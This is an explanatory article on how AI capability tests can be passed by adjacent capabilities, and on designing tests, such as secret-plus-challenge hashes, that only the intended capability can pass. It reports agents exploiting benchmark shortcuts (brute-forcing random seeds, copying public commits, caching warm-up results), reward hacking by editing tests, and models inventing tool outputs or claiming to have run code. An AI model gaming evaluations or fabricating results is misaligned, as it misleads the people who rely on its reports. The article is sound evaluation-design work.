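# Capability adjacency in AI evaluations: when a passed test proves a nearby capability and not the intended one

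## What a passed test shows, and how a nearby capability can pass it

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems use tests, or evaluations, to find out what a system can do. An evaluator gives the system a task and treats a pass as evidence of some capability. This inference fails when the system could have passed without that capability. "Capability adjacency" is a label for one common form of this failure, in which the evaluator tests for one ability or form of access but a neighbouring one is enough to pass.

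Suppose an evaluator tests whether an AI assistant can run shell commands by asking it for the current time. A shell is a program that takes typed commands and has the operating system carry them out; the command `date`, for instance, prints the computer's date and time. A correct answer doesn't prove that the assistant can run shell commands, because the software around it may include the date and time in the instructions it receives at the start of a conversation. An assistant with such instructions can answer correctly without access to a shell.

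Four terms make the error easier to locate. The *model* is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text but cannot by itself open a file or read a clock. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools. A *tool call* is a passage of the model's output in an agreed format, e.g. a request to run `date`, which the harness recognises and executes, returning the result to the model as more text. The *grader* decides whether the run passes, and can be a few lines of code, a second model or a person.

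Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tests and grades them. It adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its agent harness together. In the shell example, the model has to write a proper tool call, and the agent harness has to have a shell to send it to. The same model may therefore be able to run commands in one product and not in another, so "capability" has to cover access as well as skill.

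The model can reach the right answer in at least two ways. It can request `date` and repeat the output after the harness runs it, or it can copy the time that the harness has already put in the instructions. Both produce the same sentence, so a grader that compares this sentence with a clock will pass both.

### Sufficient and not necessary

The evaluator reasoned roughly that an assistant with a working shell can find out the time, this assistant found out the time, and so it has a working shell. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Let C be "the system has the capability" and P be "the system passes the test". The evaluator had good grounds for C → P, which means that the capability is sufficient for a pass. The conclusion requires P → C, which means that the capability is necessary for a pass, and nothing in the example supports that.

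The claim that a system that passes has the capability (P → C) is logically equivalent to the claim that a system without the capability fails (not-C → not-P). The second wording is more useful to a test designer because it describes a situation the designer can picture and often build. For example, if a system can still give the correct time after the designer removes its shell access, then asking for the time does not test shell access.

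If C → P holds, a failed test shows that the assistant lacks the capability, but a pass shows that it has the capability only if P → C holds. The time question is therefore a tolerable way to rule out shell access but a very poor way to confirm it. Even a failure is not conclusive, because an assistant that has a shell may not call it or may misread the output.

The *intended capability* is the ability or access that the evaluator wants the test to establish, in this case running shell commands. An *adjacent capability* is a different ability or access that can also satisfy the test, such as reading a timestamp in the instructions. An *alternate route* is any way of passing that does not use the intended capability. This includes using an adjacent capability, but also a lucky guess or a faulty grader, neither of which is a capability of the system. The *validation target* is the answer, state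 or event that the evaluator accepts as proof, in this case a correct statement of the time.

A *false pass* is a pass by a system that lacks the intended capability or did not use it to pass. Suppose the assistant has a shell but still copies the time from its instructions. The evaluator's conclusion is true, but this is still a false pass because the assistant would have given the same answer with the shell switched off, so the run gave no reason to believe the conclusion. An evaluator who keeps using the same question on other assistants will eventually certify one that has no shell.

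### Names for the problem in the literature

"Capability adjacency" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Researchers have written about the underlying fault under several other names, each of which locates it in a different place.

The closest match comes from work on benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools over many steps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits the path from capability to score into two links. *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. *Outcome validity* holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. The time question breaks the first link because it did not require a shell, even though the assistant stated the time correctly and the grader was right to pass it. A grader that accepted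 any string in the form of a time would break the second link, because an assistant that made up "09:00" would also pass. It helps to identify which link is broken before attempting a repair, because a better grader won't fix a task that the wrong capability can solve.

The "if and only if" in task validity also excludes tasks that a capable agent cannot solve, for example because a web service that the task depends on has stopped responding. Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. In one of the ten, a customer service simulation called τ-bench, an agent that returns empty responses passes the requests that are impossible by design. The team chose the ten largely for their popularity, so the results don't show how common these flaws are in benchmarks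 generally. They do suggest that the flaws aren't limited to obscure or hastily made tests.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, attribute the fault to the whole benchmark protocol, which has four components: the environment, the information flow, the scoring function, and a verification mechanism that supplies evidence of how the agent earned its credit. A protocol has *protocol validity* if success requires the intended capability. They point out that a sound dataset and a sound metric do not guarantee this. In the shell example, the question is sound and so is scoring the answer against a clock, but the information flow is flawed because the harness gives the model a timestamp. The same question could be reasonable evidence of shell access under a harness that supplies no time and has no other tool for finding it, but it is worthless under one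 that supplies the time, so nobody can certify a test of this kind by reading the question alone.

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) sets a stricter requirement, called discriminative validity. A benchmark fails it if a system without the target mechanism can pass, or if the benchmark cannot single out a system that has the mechanism. This requirement is easy to apply to the shell case, because everyone can agree on what it means for a command to run. It is harder to apply to the paper's own example, a proposal for machines that learn autonomously, because theories of learning differ on what a system must contain to qualify. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the general reason for this difficulty. Evaluators observe performance on particular tasks and have to infer the capability behind it, usually from tasks that draw on several capabilities at once. Shell access is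 about as concrete as a capability can be, which makes it a good teaching example. But it also makes the problem look somewhat easier than it is for a capability like "reasoning", where there is no agreed account of what would count as using it.

Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological measurement, described this problem long before anyone tested AI agents. By 1995, Messick was describing *construct-irrelevant easiness* in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. A construct is the trait that a test should measure. Irrelevant easiness arises when extraneous clues in a task let some people respond correctly in ways unrelated to that trait, or when they already know the material. For example, a reader may know the passage in a comprehension test, or a musician may have practiced the piece that an examiner sets for sight-reading. Their scores are then invalidly high. The opposite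 fault is construct-irrelevant difficulty, as when poor readers who know the history fail a history test because its prose is too dense.

Messick also argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. Similarly, a capability is adjacent only in relation to a claim. If the evaluator had claimed that "this assistant can tell users what time it is", reading the timestamp would have been the intended capability, and the question would have been a good test of it. Messick warns that people will dispute what counts as irrelevant. His example is skill in communicating mathematics, which is arguably a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of a test of the broader "mathematical power".

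A test can also be too narrow, a fault that Messick calls construct underrepresentation. If the assistant really did run `date`, the evaluator has learned that one harmless command works, which is much less than "it can run shell commands" suggests to most readers. The harness might still block every attempt to write a file or reach the network. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about permissions, that a permitted action that succeeds does not show what else the account behind it can do. This error differs from a false pass because the intended capability did produce the answer, but the evaluator overstated how much of that capability the answer covered.

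### Clever Hans

A horse named Hans produced the best-known false passes in the history of psychology. His owner, a Mr. von Osten, exhibited him in Berlin in 1904, where he appeared to read, spell and do arithmetic, giving most of his answers by tapping a forefoot. Thousands of spectators failed to find a signal. A sceptical zoologist named Schillings was convinced after he got correct answers while von Osten was away. His test changed only the person asking the questions. It seemed to rule out the suspicion that von Osten was directing the horse, but every questioner still knew the right answer, and Hans could still see every questioner.

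*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports experiments that varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see him. In some trials, Pfungst had cards with numerals held up so that only the horse could see them. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders to keep the questioner out of sight.

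| What Pfungst varied | Correct with the usual conditions | Correct with the condition removed |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner knows the numeral on the card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Questioners know the sum | 29 of 31 trials | 3 of 31 trials |
| Horse can see the questioner | 89% of 56 trials | 6% of 35 trials |

With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Hans could sometimes see past the edge, and in 39 of 108 trials the experimenters could not tell whether he had seen the questioner. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signal, and Pfungst notes that several observers had made this mistake.

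Pfungst then found the signal. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the expected number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements deliberately. In one trial he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave the same result. The intended capability was arithmetic, and the adjacent one was detecting head movements so small that onlookers never noticed them unless they already knew about them. That ability was itself remarkable, so an alternate route to passing a test need not be easy, and an evaluator who looks only for simple tricks may miss it.

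### Reward hacking and contamination

Before these experiments, a commission of thirteen men had examined Hans and reported in September 1904 that it found no trickery. That was the question it had set out to answer, and von Osten's honesty had no bearing on whether Hans could add. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who led the later investigation, complains in his introduction to Pfungst's book that many people took the report as a finding that the horse could think.

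AI evaluators can make the same mistake when they treat false passes as cheating. *Reward hacking*, the pursuit of a score by means the designers did not intend, can produce false passes, for example when a coding agent edits the tests it is supposed to satisfy. But a system can also pass falsely without pursuing a score. The assistant that reads the time from its instructions breaks no rule and exploits no weakness. It answers a user's question from the best information it has, as most people would want it to. Shao and colleagues, who use "reward hacking" somewhat more broadly, point out that ordinary searching, caching or reading of files can comply fully with the rules and still invalidate a measurement, and that a broken scoring path can yield a misleading score without any strategic behaviour by the agent.

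An attempted shortcut also does not always produce a false pass, since an agent may copy leaked answers into its submission and receive no credit for them. Looking only for suspicious conduct is too narrow a check, because a run in which the agent behaved impeccably may still provide no evidence of the intended capability. In the shell example, an instruction not to cheat would have made no difference.

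*Contamination* is the other near neighbour. It means that the test's questions or answers were in the model's training data, so the model can recall what it should have had to work out. Messick's reader who already knows the passage is the human equivalent. The usual remedy is to write new questions that no model can have seen in training, but this leaves several other ways to pass without the intended capability. In the time question, for example, no training data can contain the moment at which an evaluator will later run the test, yet the assistant still passes without a shell because the answer is in its instructions. Answers can also leak inside the test environment. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a benchmark for writing graphics-processor code, which left correct results in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them.

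## Stating the claim and listing the other routes to a pass

A designer has to write down what a pass should prove before looking for other ways to pass, because a route only counts as "other" in relation to a claim. "This assistant can run shell commands" sounds exact enough, but it contains at least six claims, and each can be true while the next is false:

1. The model can write a well-formed request to run a command.
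2. The harness offers the model a shell tool.
3. A process really starts when the model makes the request.
4. The process runs on the machine that the evaluator has in mind.
5. It has the permissions that the evaluator has in mind.
6. The assistant can run any command, and not only those on a list.

### From a request to a running command

In OpenAI's guide to its shell tool, each use of the shell is recorded as a `shell_call`, which contains the commands the model requests, and a `shell_call_output`, which contains the result, including an exit code or a note that the command timed out. A `shell_call` alone shows only that the model can request a command. If the developer supplies the shell, the developer's own code controls what happens next, and OpenAI advises inspecting every command before running it.

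Even an output item doesn't prove that a command ran. The guide includes sample code for developers who bring their own shell. The sample's instructions tell the model that it can execute shell commands, and its harness offers the tool and approves every call automatically. The part that should run the command is a placeholder that returns the text "Shell is not available. Needs to be implemented first." A model that took this message into account would report the error, but if a team shipped the sample unchanged, the model could use the shell tool correctly and no command would run.

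Working harnesses also reject some tool calls. *StateMirror* (2026) drew on a public corpus of 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, and confirmed 9,595 tool calls that it classes as hallucinated. The harness rejected 4,880 of these, and the other 4,715 failed during execution. The counts are weak evidence of how often coding agents make such calls, because the researchers kept 3,560 failed runs and only 838 successful ones, but they are a good reason not to count every requested command as one that ran.

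Shell commands can also run in different places. OpenAI's hosted shell runs in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers, without administrator rights and by default without outbound network access. The local version runs on the developer's own machine, and one of the guide's examples asks the model to find the largest PDF in the Documents folder. The command `date` works in both places, but the PDF search fails in a container that has no access to the folder. A user who hears that the assistant "can run shell commands" may well expect it to find that PDF.

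The range of permitted commands is probably the easiest part of the claim to overlook. ZeroClaw, an open-source agent harness, lets a model run only the shell commands on a list, which by default included `wc`, `head` and `tail` but not `date`. When a model requested `date`, the harness refused, and the model told the user that the command was "blocked by security policy". In a code change titled *fix(agent): inject full datetime into system prompt and allow date command*, the developers added `date` to the list. They also added the date and time, to the second, to the model's instructions, which had previously given only the time zone. The developers note that this second addition makes the command largely unnecessary.

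These few lines of code changed what the time question measures. Before the change, an assistant that could count the words in a file through its shell would still fail the question, either by reporting the refusal or by making up a date, and the developers had seen both. This was a false failure for an evaluator who wanted to know whether the assistant had a shell. After the change, the assistant can run one more command, but it can also pass just by reading its instructions. Even a confirmed run of `date` would show only that the shell allows `date`.

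A usable claim might therefore read: "In this version of the harness, with its default settings, this model can start any program installed in the test container, as an ordinary user without network access." The wording is clumsy, but it lets the designer check, for each phrase, whether the model would still pass the test if that phrase were false.

### The model alone, or the model in its harness

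Evaluators often leave the harness out of the claim because they want to describe the model itself. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover, suggest how risky this is. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a best score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider. The model has to decide what to write in the notes it carries forward through the game. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

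The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, and at the low setting it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7%. OpenAI described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in the higher numbers, but ARC Prize made the Astra comparison.

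The two scores support different claims, though neither is a false pass in itself, since neither harness revealed the solutions. If the claim is that Astra can work out for itself what it will need to remember, the adapter provides another route to a pass, because software preserves reasoning that the model would otherwise have had to summarise in its notes. The adapter is the appropriate test of whether a customer who uses OpenAI's features can get these games solved, and the Standard harness would understate that result.

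ARC Prize labels the two conditions separately, but news coverage dropped the labels. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

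### Whether the route matters

Some evaluators want to know whether a system can do a task by any route, while others want to know whether it can do the task in a particular way. In the first case, a pass by an unexpected route is legitimate.

Shao and colleagues describe a run in which an agent was asked to add a data-import feature to OpenLibrary, an open-source library catalogue. The task's identifier contained the ID of a public commit (a recorded change to the project's source). The agent downloaded the public repository, searched its history for the change that added the feature, and copied the relevant files. This was a fair pass if the claim is that the agent can deliver a working feature for this project given internet access, but a false pass if the claim is that it can work out and write the feature itself.

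Evaluators can ask whether the route will exist where someone intends to rely on the result. A company that wants an agent to work on its private code has no public history for the agent to search, so the OpenLibrary pass is almost no evidence that the agent can do that work. In other settings, an unintended route should count. A security team may want to know whether an assistant could start a program on a server. If the assistant does this through a scheduled job without using its shell tool, the team should still record a yes, because disqualifying the run would understate the danger. A product team that wants to know whether the shell tool works has to disqualify the same run.

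The designer should decide before the first run which ways of passing the test will count. Otherwise, whoever decides whether a surprising success counts will already know who benefits from the decision.

### Routes to the current time

Suppose the evaluator settles on the narrower claim that the assistant can run a command through its shell tool. The next step is to list every other way the right time could get into its answer.

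The first place to look is the system prompt, the instructions that the harness gives the model at the start. One version of Anthropic's *System Prompts* says that Claude's web and mobile apps use the prompt to provide information such as the current date at the start of every conversation, and that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which developers use to build their own products on the model. The same model may therefore be given the date in Anthropic's app but not in a developer's program.

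A prompt that gives the model the date may not give it the time. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024), a German-language copy of the page for an older model, contains the words "The current date is" followed by a placeholder named `currentDateTime`. An evaluator can't tell from the name alone whether the harness also fills in the hour. ZeroClaw's code, by contrast, specifies hours, minutes and seconds. The evaluator needs to see the prompt as the model receives it, with the placeholders filled in.

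A second route is a tool that returns the time without a shell. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave models a small set of functions such as `get_weather` and `create_event`, and a developer can add a clock function in the same way. This route can fool an evaluator who skims the trace, because the trace contains a real tool call and result.

General-purpose tools can do the same. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes the models and their safety tests, lists web browsing and Python among the models' tools. With web browsing, a model may find a page that displays the current time, although a search engine's stored copy could be hours old. With Python, it can read the computer's clock in a single line. Python is the closest neighbour of all because it runs a process, which would satisfy an evaluator whose claim was "can execute code" but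 doesn't show that the shell tool works.

The conversation may contain the time. Some chat software attaches a time to every message, and users paste in emails and log files that contain timestamps. A user can also reveal the time without meaning to, for instance by writing "my three o'clock call starts in ten minutes, what time is it?" Evaluators do this too, and even "Good morning" narrows the time to a few hours.

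A model with no information can still guess. If the grader accepts any answer within *m* minutes of the correct one, and the model picks a minute of the day at random, the chance of a pass is

(2*m* + 1) / 1,440.

For a tolerance of five minutes, this is 11/1,440, or about 0.8%. It doubles if the grader ignores the difference between morning and afternoon. If all the tests are run within an eight-hour working day and the model guesses within those hours, it rises to 11/480, or about 2.3%. Even at the 0.8% rate, an evaluator who asks 50 assistants without clock access once each has roughly a one-in-three chance of passing at least one of them.

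### Invented output

A language model can also produce text that looks like the output of a command that never ran. This is a separate route to a pass because it requires no information about the answer, only a grader who can't tell the difference. An invented time will rarely match a clock, but an invented list of files will pass if the grader doesn't know which files are there.

Willison (2023) gives an early demonstration in *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*. ChatGPT could not open web pages in March 2023, but many users believed it could because it would summarise an article when given its address. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, made up four addresses on the news site Ars Technica and asked for summaries. ChatGPT refused three. It said that an article about Taylor Swift secretly being a panda was fictional, and it rejected one about her support for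 science education as a future event because its address was dated March 2023. When he changed the year to 2021, ChatGPT confidently summarised the nonexistent article.

The refusals helped make the behaviour convincing. ChatGPT seemed to be separating real pages from false ones, and Willison writes that the first two refusals briefly made him wonder whether it had gained web access. It was instead judging whether the address was plausible, which is an adjacent capability. In August 2024 he added a note that ChatGPT could now browse, so the experiment no longer applies to ChatGPT.

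He also reports a subtler case from the same period. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could answer questions about a web page accurately, but a Microsoft executive confirmed that it read the most recent copy in Bing's search index without making a live request to the site. A correct summary was good evidence that the chatbot had the page's contents, but not that it could fetch a page.

The same problem appeared with code. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 frequently claimed to have run Python programs, although Transluce had tested it without any tool for running code. According to OpenAI's system card, the released o3 did have a Python tool. The claim "o3 can run Python" was therefore false in Transluce's set-up and true in OpenAI's product, and the model might have made it in either.

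Gurram measured how often this happens and found a large part of the cause in the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools. He re-scored 33,583 traces from 13 agents that used simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of traces reported tool results when the agent had executed no call. His harness first checks the model's text for a line that begins "Final Answer:". If a model writes a tool request and a final answer together, the run ends before the harness executes the request, and the user receives an answer that looks as if it came from the tool. A stricter harness would have stopped the model after the request, run the tool and returned the result.

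Whether such answers pass depends on the grader. One grader that Gurram examined looked for certain words from a reference text that described the task but did not contain the answer. For the reference "Weather analysis for Mumbai", a reply could pass by including the word "weather". Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on 306 traces under this grader, but only 5.6% when Gurram checked the same traces for the right tool calls and for values that the tools had returned. Human graders who saw only the task descriptions did not reliably catch the problem either. They disagreed with his automatic check on 18 traces, and in eight the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

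The models in Gurram's preprint are several generations old, so his percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the fault in the harness could still affect any model that writes a request and an answer together.

A model can also invent an answer after a real tool call. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool that returned nothing usable. Their main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and questions with a single exact answer, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model answered dishonestly in 14.1% of cases, nearly always by asserting a value that the tool had not supplied and occasionally by giving a false reason for declining. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but returned a redacted value.

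In a test of shell access, a trace can therefore contain a shell call followed by a plausible answer and still be a false pass. The evaluator has to confirm that the command's output contained the answer. The finding also matters for harness design, because a model is more likely to invent an answer when the harness reports success for a failed command. Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses to 0.87% by adding one sentence that required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked.

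### Why the system's own account is weak evidence

OpenAI's help page *How to Ask ChatGPT About Its Features* warns against asking the assistant which tools it has, though that would be much simpler. It explains that ChatGPT can describe the features of the current chat but can't observe how its systems are running. ChatGPT produces a reply such as "I don't currently have access to memory" from the conversation so far, even though it may sound like the result of a check.

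If ChatGPT wrongly reports that a feature is missing, OpenAI suggests that the user type "You now have access to memory." This may well correct the answer, but it also shows that the answer is weak evidence of which features the model has. A model's description of its tools draws on the tool descriptions in its instructions, training data about similar products, and what the user has just told it. Any of these can be wrong about the software that is running. In OpenAI's placeholder code, for example, the instructions describe a shell that does not exist, so a model that relied on them would wrongly report that it could run commands.

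These accounts can be wrong in either direction, so an evaluator can't fix the problem by trusting only the denials. But they still have some value. The ZeroClaw model that reported a block by security policy was right, because the harness had just sent it the refusal. A report of a specific recent result deserves more weight than a general statement about access, and the evaluator can check it against the trace.

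OpenAI advises users to ask for the action directly, e.g. to ask ChatGPT to save a note. This is sound, but OpenAI also tells users that ChatGPT will confirm whether the action worked. That confirmation is another statement by the model, so the evaluator should check that the note exists.

Published documentation also has gaps. A newer version of Anthropic's *System prompts* says that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. Willison pointed out in April 2026 that the published prompts also leave out the tool descriptions, the part an evaluator would most like to read. The newer page no longer gives the current date as an example of what the prompt provides, but the prompt may still include it.

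An evaluator can therefore best list the routes by reading the complete text that the harness sends to the model in the test itself, including the tool descriptions. Evaluators testing somebody else's product often can't get this text. It is then safer to assume that the model has the date and time, and to choose a question that neither would help answer.

### Checking the list

A list drawn up from one example will be incomplete. Shao and colleagues offer a useful check on it, because they sort unintended shortcuts by where each enters a benchmark. They distinguish five such places, which they call exposure sources.

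An *answer source* is public or familiar material that contains the solution, like the project history in the OpenLibrary case. The time question has no fixed answer for a model to remember, but the question in OpenAI's sample code does. It asks for the version of Node.js, a common programming environment, and the same guide says that the hosted container comes with version 22.16. A model that saw the guide in training could answer correctly without running anything.

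*Hidden state* covers files the agent can read but shouldn't be able to, and settings or other details, such as a timestamp in the system prompt, that reveal something the agent was supposed to find out itself.

The *generation mechanism* is the way the benchmark produces its tasks, and it becomes an exposure when it is predictable. In one probe that Shao and colleagues built, the agent had to work out from data which variables caused which others. The program that generated the problems always listed causes before their effects. By using this order, the agent raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 without inferring any causal direction from the data. The time question would have the same exposure if a script started every test at nine in the morning, because "09:00" would then be a much better guess than the formula for random guessing suggests.

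*Interaction feedback* means that the grader's responses reveal the answer. Suppose the grader allows repeated attempts and replies "earlier" or "later" to each wrong one. The assistant can then find the right minute among the 1,440 in a day in at most 11 guesses by halving the remaining range each time, because 2<sup>11</sup> is 2,048.

The *evaluation pipeline* covers faults in the harness and the grader. If the grader is a second model without access to a clock, it can only judge whether the stated time looks plausible.

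The check found two routes that working through the time question had missed, the predictable schedule and the feedback. It doesn't replace working through the question, because the five sources don't obviously cover a clock tool, which may be a proper feature of the product, or a lucky guess, which requires no exposure at all. The table combines both lists and gives a question for each route that a designer can ask about any other test.

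| Route | In the time test | Exposure source | Question for any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Timestamp in the system prompt | Hidden state | What does the model receive before it acts? |
| Neighbouring tool | Clock function or Python | None of the five | Which other tools could return the same answer? |
| Public material | Web page that displays the time | Answer source | Could a search, a stored copy or training data supply the answer? |
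| Earlier messages and files | Time on a message, email or log entry | Hidden state | What do the conversation and its attachments contain? |
| Hint | "My three o'clock call starts in ten minutes" | Hidden state | Does the wording of the question narrow the answer? |
| Predictable test | Every run starts at 09:00 | Generation mechanism | Does the answer follow a pattern from run to run? |
| Repeated attempts | "Earlier" or "later" after each guess | Interaction feedback | What can the system learn from a failed attempt? |
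| Luck | Guess within the grader's tolerance | None of the five | How often would guessing pass, over all the runs? |
| Invented output | Plausible time, and a grader with no clock | Evaluation pipeline | Could the grader tell a made-up answer from a real one? |

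## Choosing an answer that only the intended capability can produce

Once a designer has listed the alternate routes, it is usually easier to change the question so that most of them can't supply the right answer than to close them one at a time. Closing them would mean deleting the timestamp from the instructions, then removing the clock tool, then cutting off web access. In the shell example, the claim is still that the assistant can run a command through its shell tool, and the evaluator looks only at the assistant's reply.

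### From the time of day to a computed secret

The time is the weakest answer in the series because a model can get it in almost any way, including by a blind guess, which has a 1 in 1,440 chance of being right to the minute.

The evaluator could ask instead for the machine's name or operating system version, which a model can't get from clock tools, greetings or timestamps. But these facts rarely change, and other people know them. OpenAI documents some of the software versions in its hosted container, and coding harnesses often include the operating system in the model's instructions to help it write suitable commands. Many machines have names like `localhost` or `ubuntu`, which a model could guess. An unusual name only prevents guessing. Docker, a common program for running containers, by default gives each one a name of twelve hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f), which a model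 is unlikely to guess, but any tool that can open a file can read the name in `/etc/hostname`.

A random secret is a better answer. Just before the run, the evaluator's script writes a *nonce*, a random value generated for that run, to a file on the target machine, and the evaluator asks for the file's contents. The system can't have seen the value in training or in published documentation, and an invented value won't match. But the system can still pass without running a command if it has a file-reading tool, which many harnesses offer alongside the shell. Some harnesses also automatically load files from a project folder into the model's instructions, so a system can read a nonce stored there without using any tool.

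To exclude tools that only read, the evaluator can ask for the result of an operation. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of fixed length, and there is no known way to predict the string without doing the calculation. If the question contains a nonce and asks for its SHA-256 hash, a file-reading tool can't produce the answer. However, the calculation doesn't have to run on the target machine. A Python tool on the provider's servers or a web page that computes hashes can do it. For a short text, the calculation consists of 64 rounds of simple operations on 32-bit numbers, so a model that reasons at length might work through it in writing.

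The secret file requires access to the machine but no execution, and the hash requires a calculation but no access to the machine. The evaluator can require both by putting a secret *s* on the machine and a fresh challenge *c* in the question, then asking for

SHA-256(*s* followed by *c*).

The grader knows both values and can compute the right answer. Someone who has only the question lacks *s*, and no file written in advance can contain the answer because *c* did not exist yet. The evaluator can also change the command between runs, for example by asking for a hash of the file's lines in reverse order in one run and in alphabetical order in the next. A tool that only reports file checksums will then fail, and a pass is evidence of slightly more of what people mean by "shell commands".

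An assistant can still pass this test without using a shell, by reading *s* with its file tool and hashing it with Python on another machine. The evaluator can prevent this by making the secret available only to a running program. On Linux, an administrator can install a compiled program that ordinary users may run but not read. If that program contains *s* and prints the right hash for any *c* it receives, a file tool with an ordinary user's permissions can't extract the secret.

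That leaves other tools that can start a program on the same machine, such as a local Python tool. They would return the same answer as the shell, so the evaluator can't tell them apart by choosing a different answer. The evaluator has to remove the other tools for the test, inspect the record of the run, or accept the broader claim that the assistant can start programs on this machine.

| Answer the evaluator asks for | Main routes still open | Rule that would close them |
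|---|---|---|
| Current time | Instructions, clock tool, guessing | Too large to guess, and absent from the prompt |
| Machine's name or system version | Documentation, instructions, common defaults | Fresh for each run |
| Random secret in a file | File-reading tool | Changed by the operation, not merely copied |
| Hash of a nonce in the question | Code tool on another machine | Dependent on something present only where the capability reaches |
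| Hash of a secret on the machine and a fresh challenge | File tool combined with a code tool elsewhere, or another code tool on the same machine | Out of reach of the other tools, separately and together |

### How large, and how random

If an answer is equally likely to be any of 2<sup>*k*</sup> values, a blind guess passes with probability 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, and the chance of at least one lucky pass in *N* attempts is at most *N*/2<sup>*k*</sup>. A time of day given to the minute has 1,440 possible values, or about 10.5 bits. A 128-bit nonce has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

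This is far more than most tests need. To keep the chance of a lucky pass below ε over *N* attempts, the evaluator needs

*k* ≥ log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/ε).

For a million attempts and a tolerance of one in a billion, this gives about 50 bits. A hexadecimal character carries four bits, so 13 characters are enough. Longer nonces are easy to generate, but the assistant has to reproduce the answer exactly, so it is sensible to ask for only the first 16 characters of a hash.

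The arithmetic assumes the value really is random. Most software calculates "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed, and anyone who finds the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. Shao and colleagues describe a probe in which an agent had to write a strategy for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round to within 10<sup>−12</sup>. It then could work out the best option in every round, and its score rose from about 0.4, the level of a genuine strategy, to a perfect 1.0. A search through 200,000 seeds covers less than 18 bits, however many digits the resulting numbers have. Using the current second as the seed is no better, because a day has only 86,400 seconds. Drawing seeds from a cryptographic source fixes the problem, because there are too many possible seeds for an agent to search.

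The operation can also throw randomness away. If the evaluator plants a secret of 32 hexadecimal characters and asks how many characters the file contains, the answer is the same in every run. Asking how often the letter "a" occurs is only slightly better, because an assistant that always says "twice" will be right about 28% of the time. A guesser's best chance of passing is the probability of the most common answer,

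max<sub>*y*</sub> P(*f*(*s*) = *y*),

where *f* is the operation and *s* is the secret. A hash keeps this chance tiny, while a count or a yes-or-no question usually doesn't.

An evaluator can also lose the benefit of a fresh value by using it twice. In another of Shao and colleagues' probes, a benchmark measured how fast a program ran, but first ran it three times on the same inputs as a warm-up. The agent's program saved its results during the warm-up, then looked them up in about 0.009 milliseconds during the timed run. The inputs have to be new for each measurement, not just for each run of the benchmark. Similarly, if an evaluator asks ten shell questions about one secret, the assistant may run a command for the first and reuse what it learned for the rest.

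### Where the evaluator keeps the answer

A grader needs a copy of the right answer for comparison, and an agent that finds this copy can use it to pass without doing the task. Shao and colleagues found an example in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks. In one task, an agent had to write a fast program for matching records between two tables. The environment already contained the expected number of matches and a checksum in a folder named `/tests/`, and a program could have returned those values without matching any records. The agent under test ignored them and wrote a program that did the matching, so there was no false pass, but another agent could use the stored values.

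The best version of the shell test would have the same flaw if the setup script calculated the expected hash and saved it on the target machine, because the assistant could again pass with only a file-reading tool. The grader should calculate the hash somewhere the assistant can't reach.

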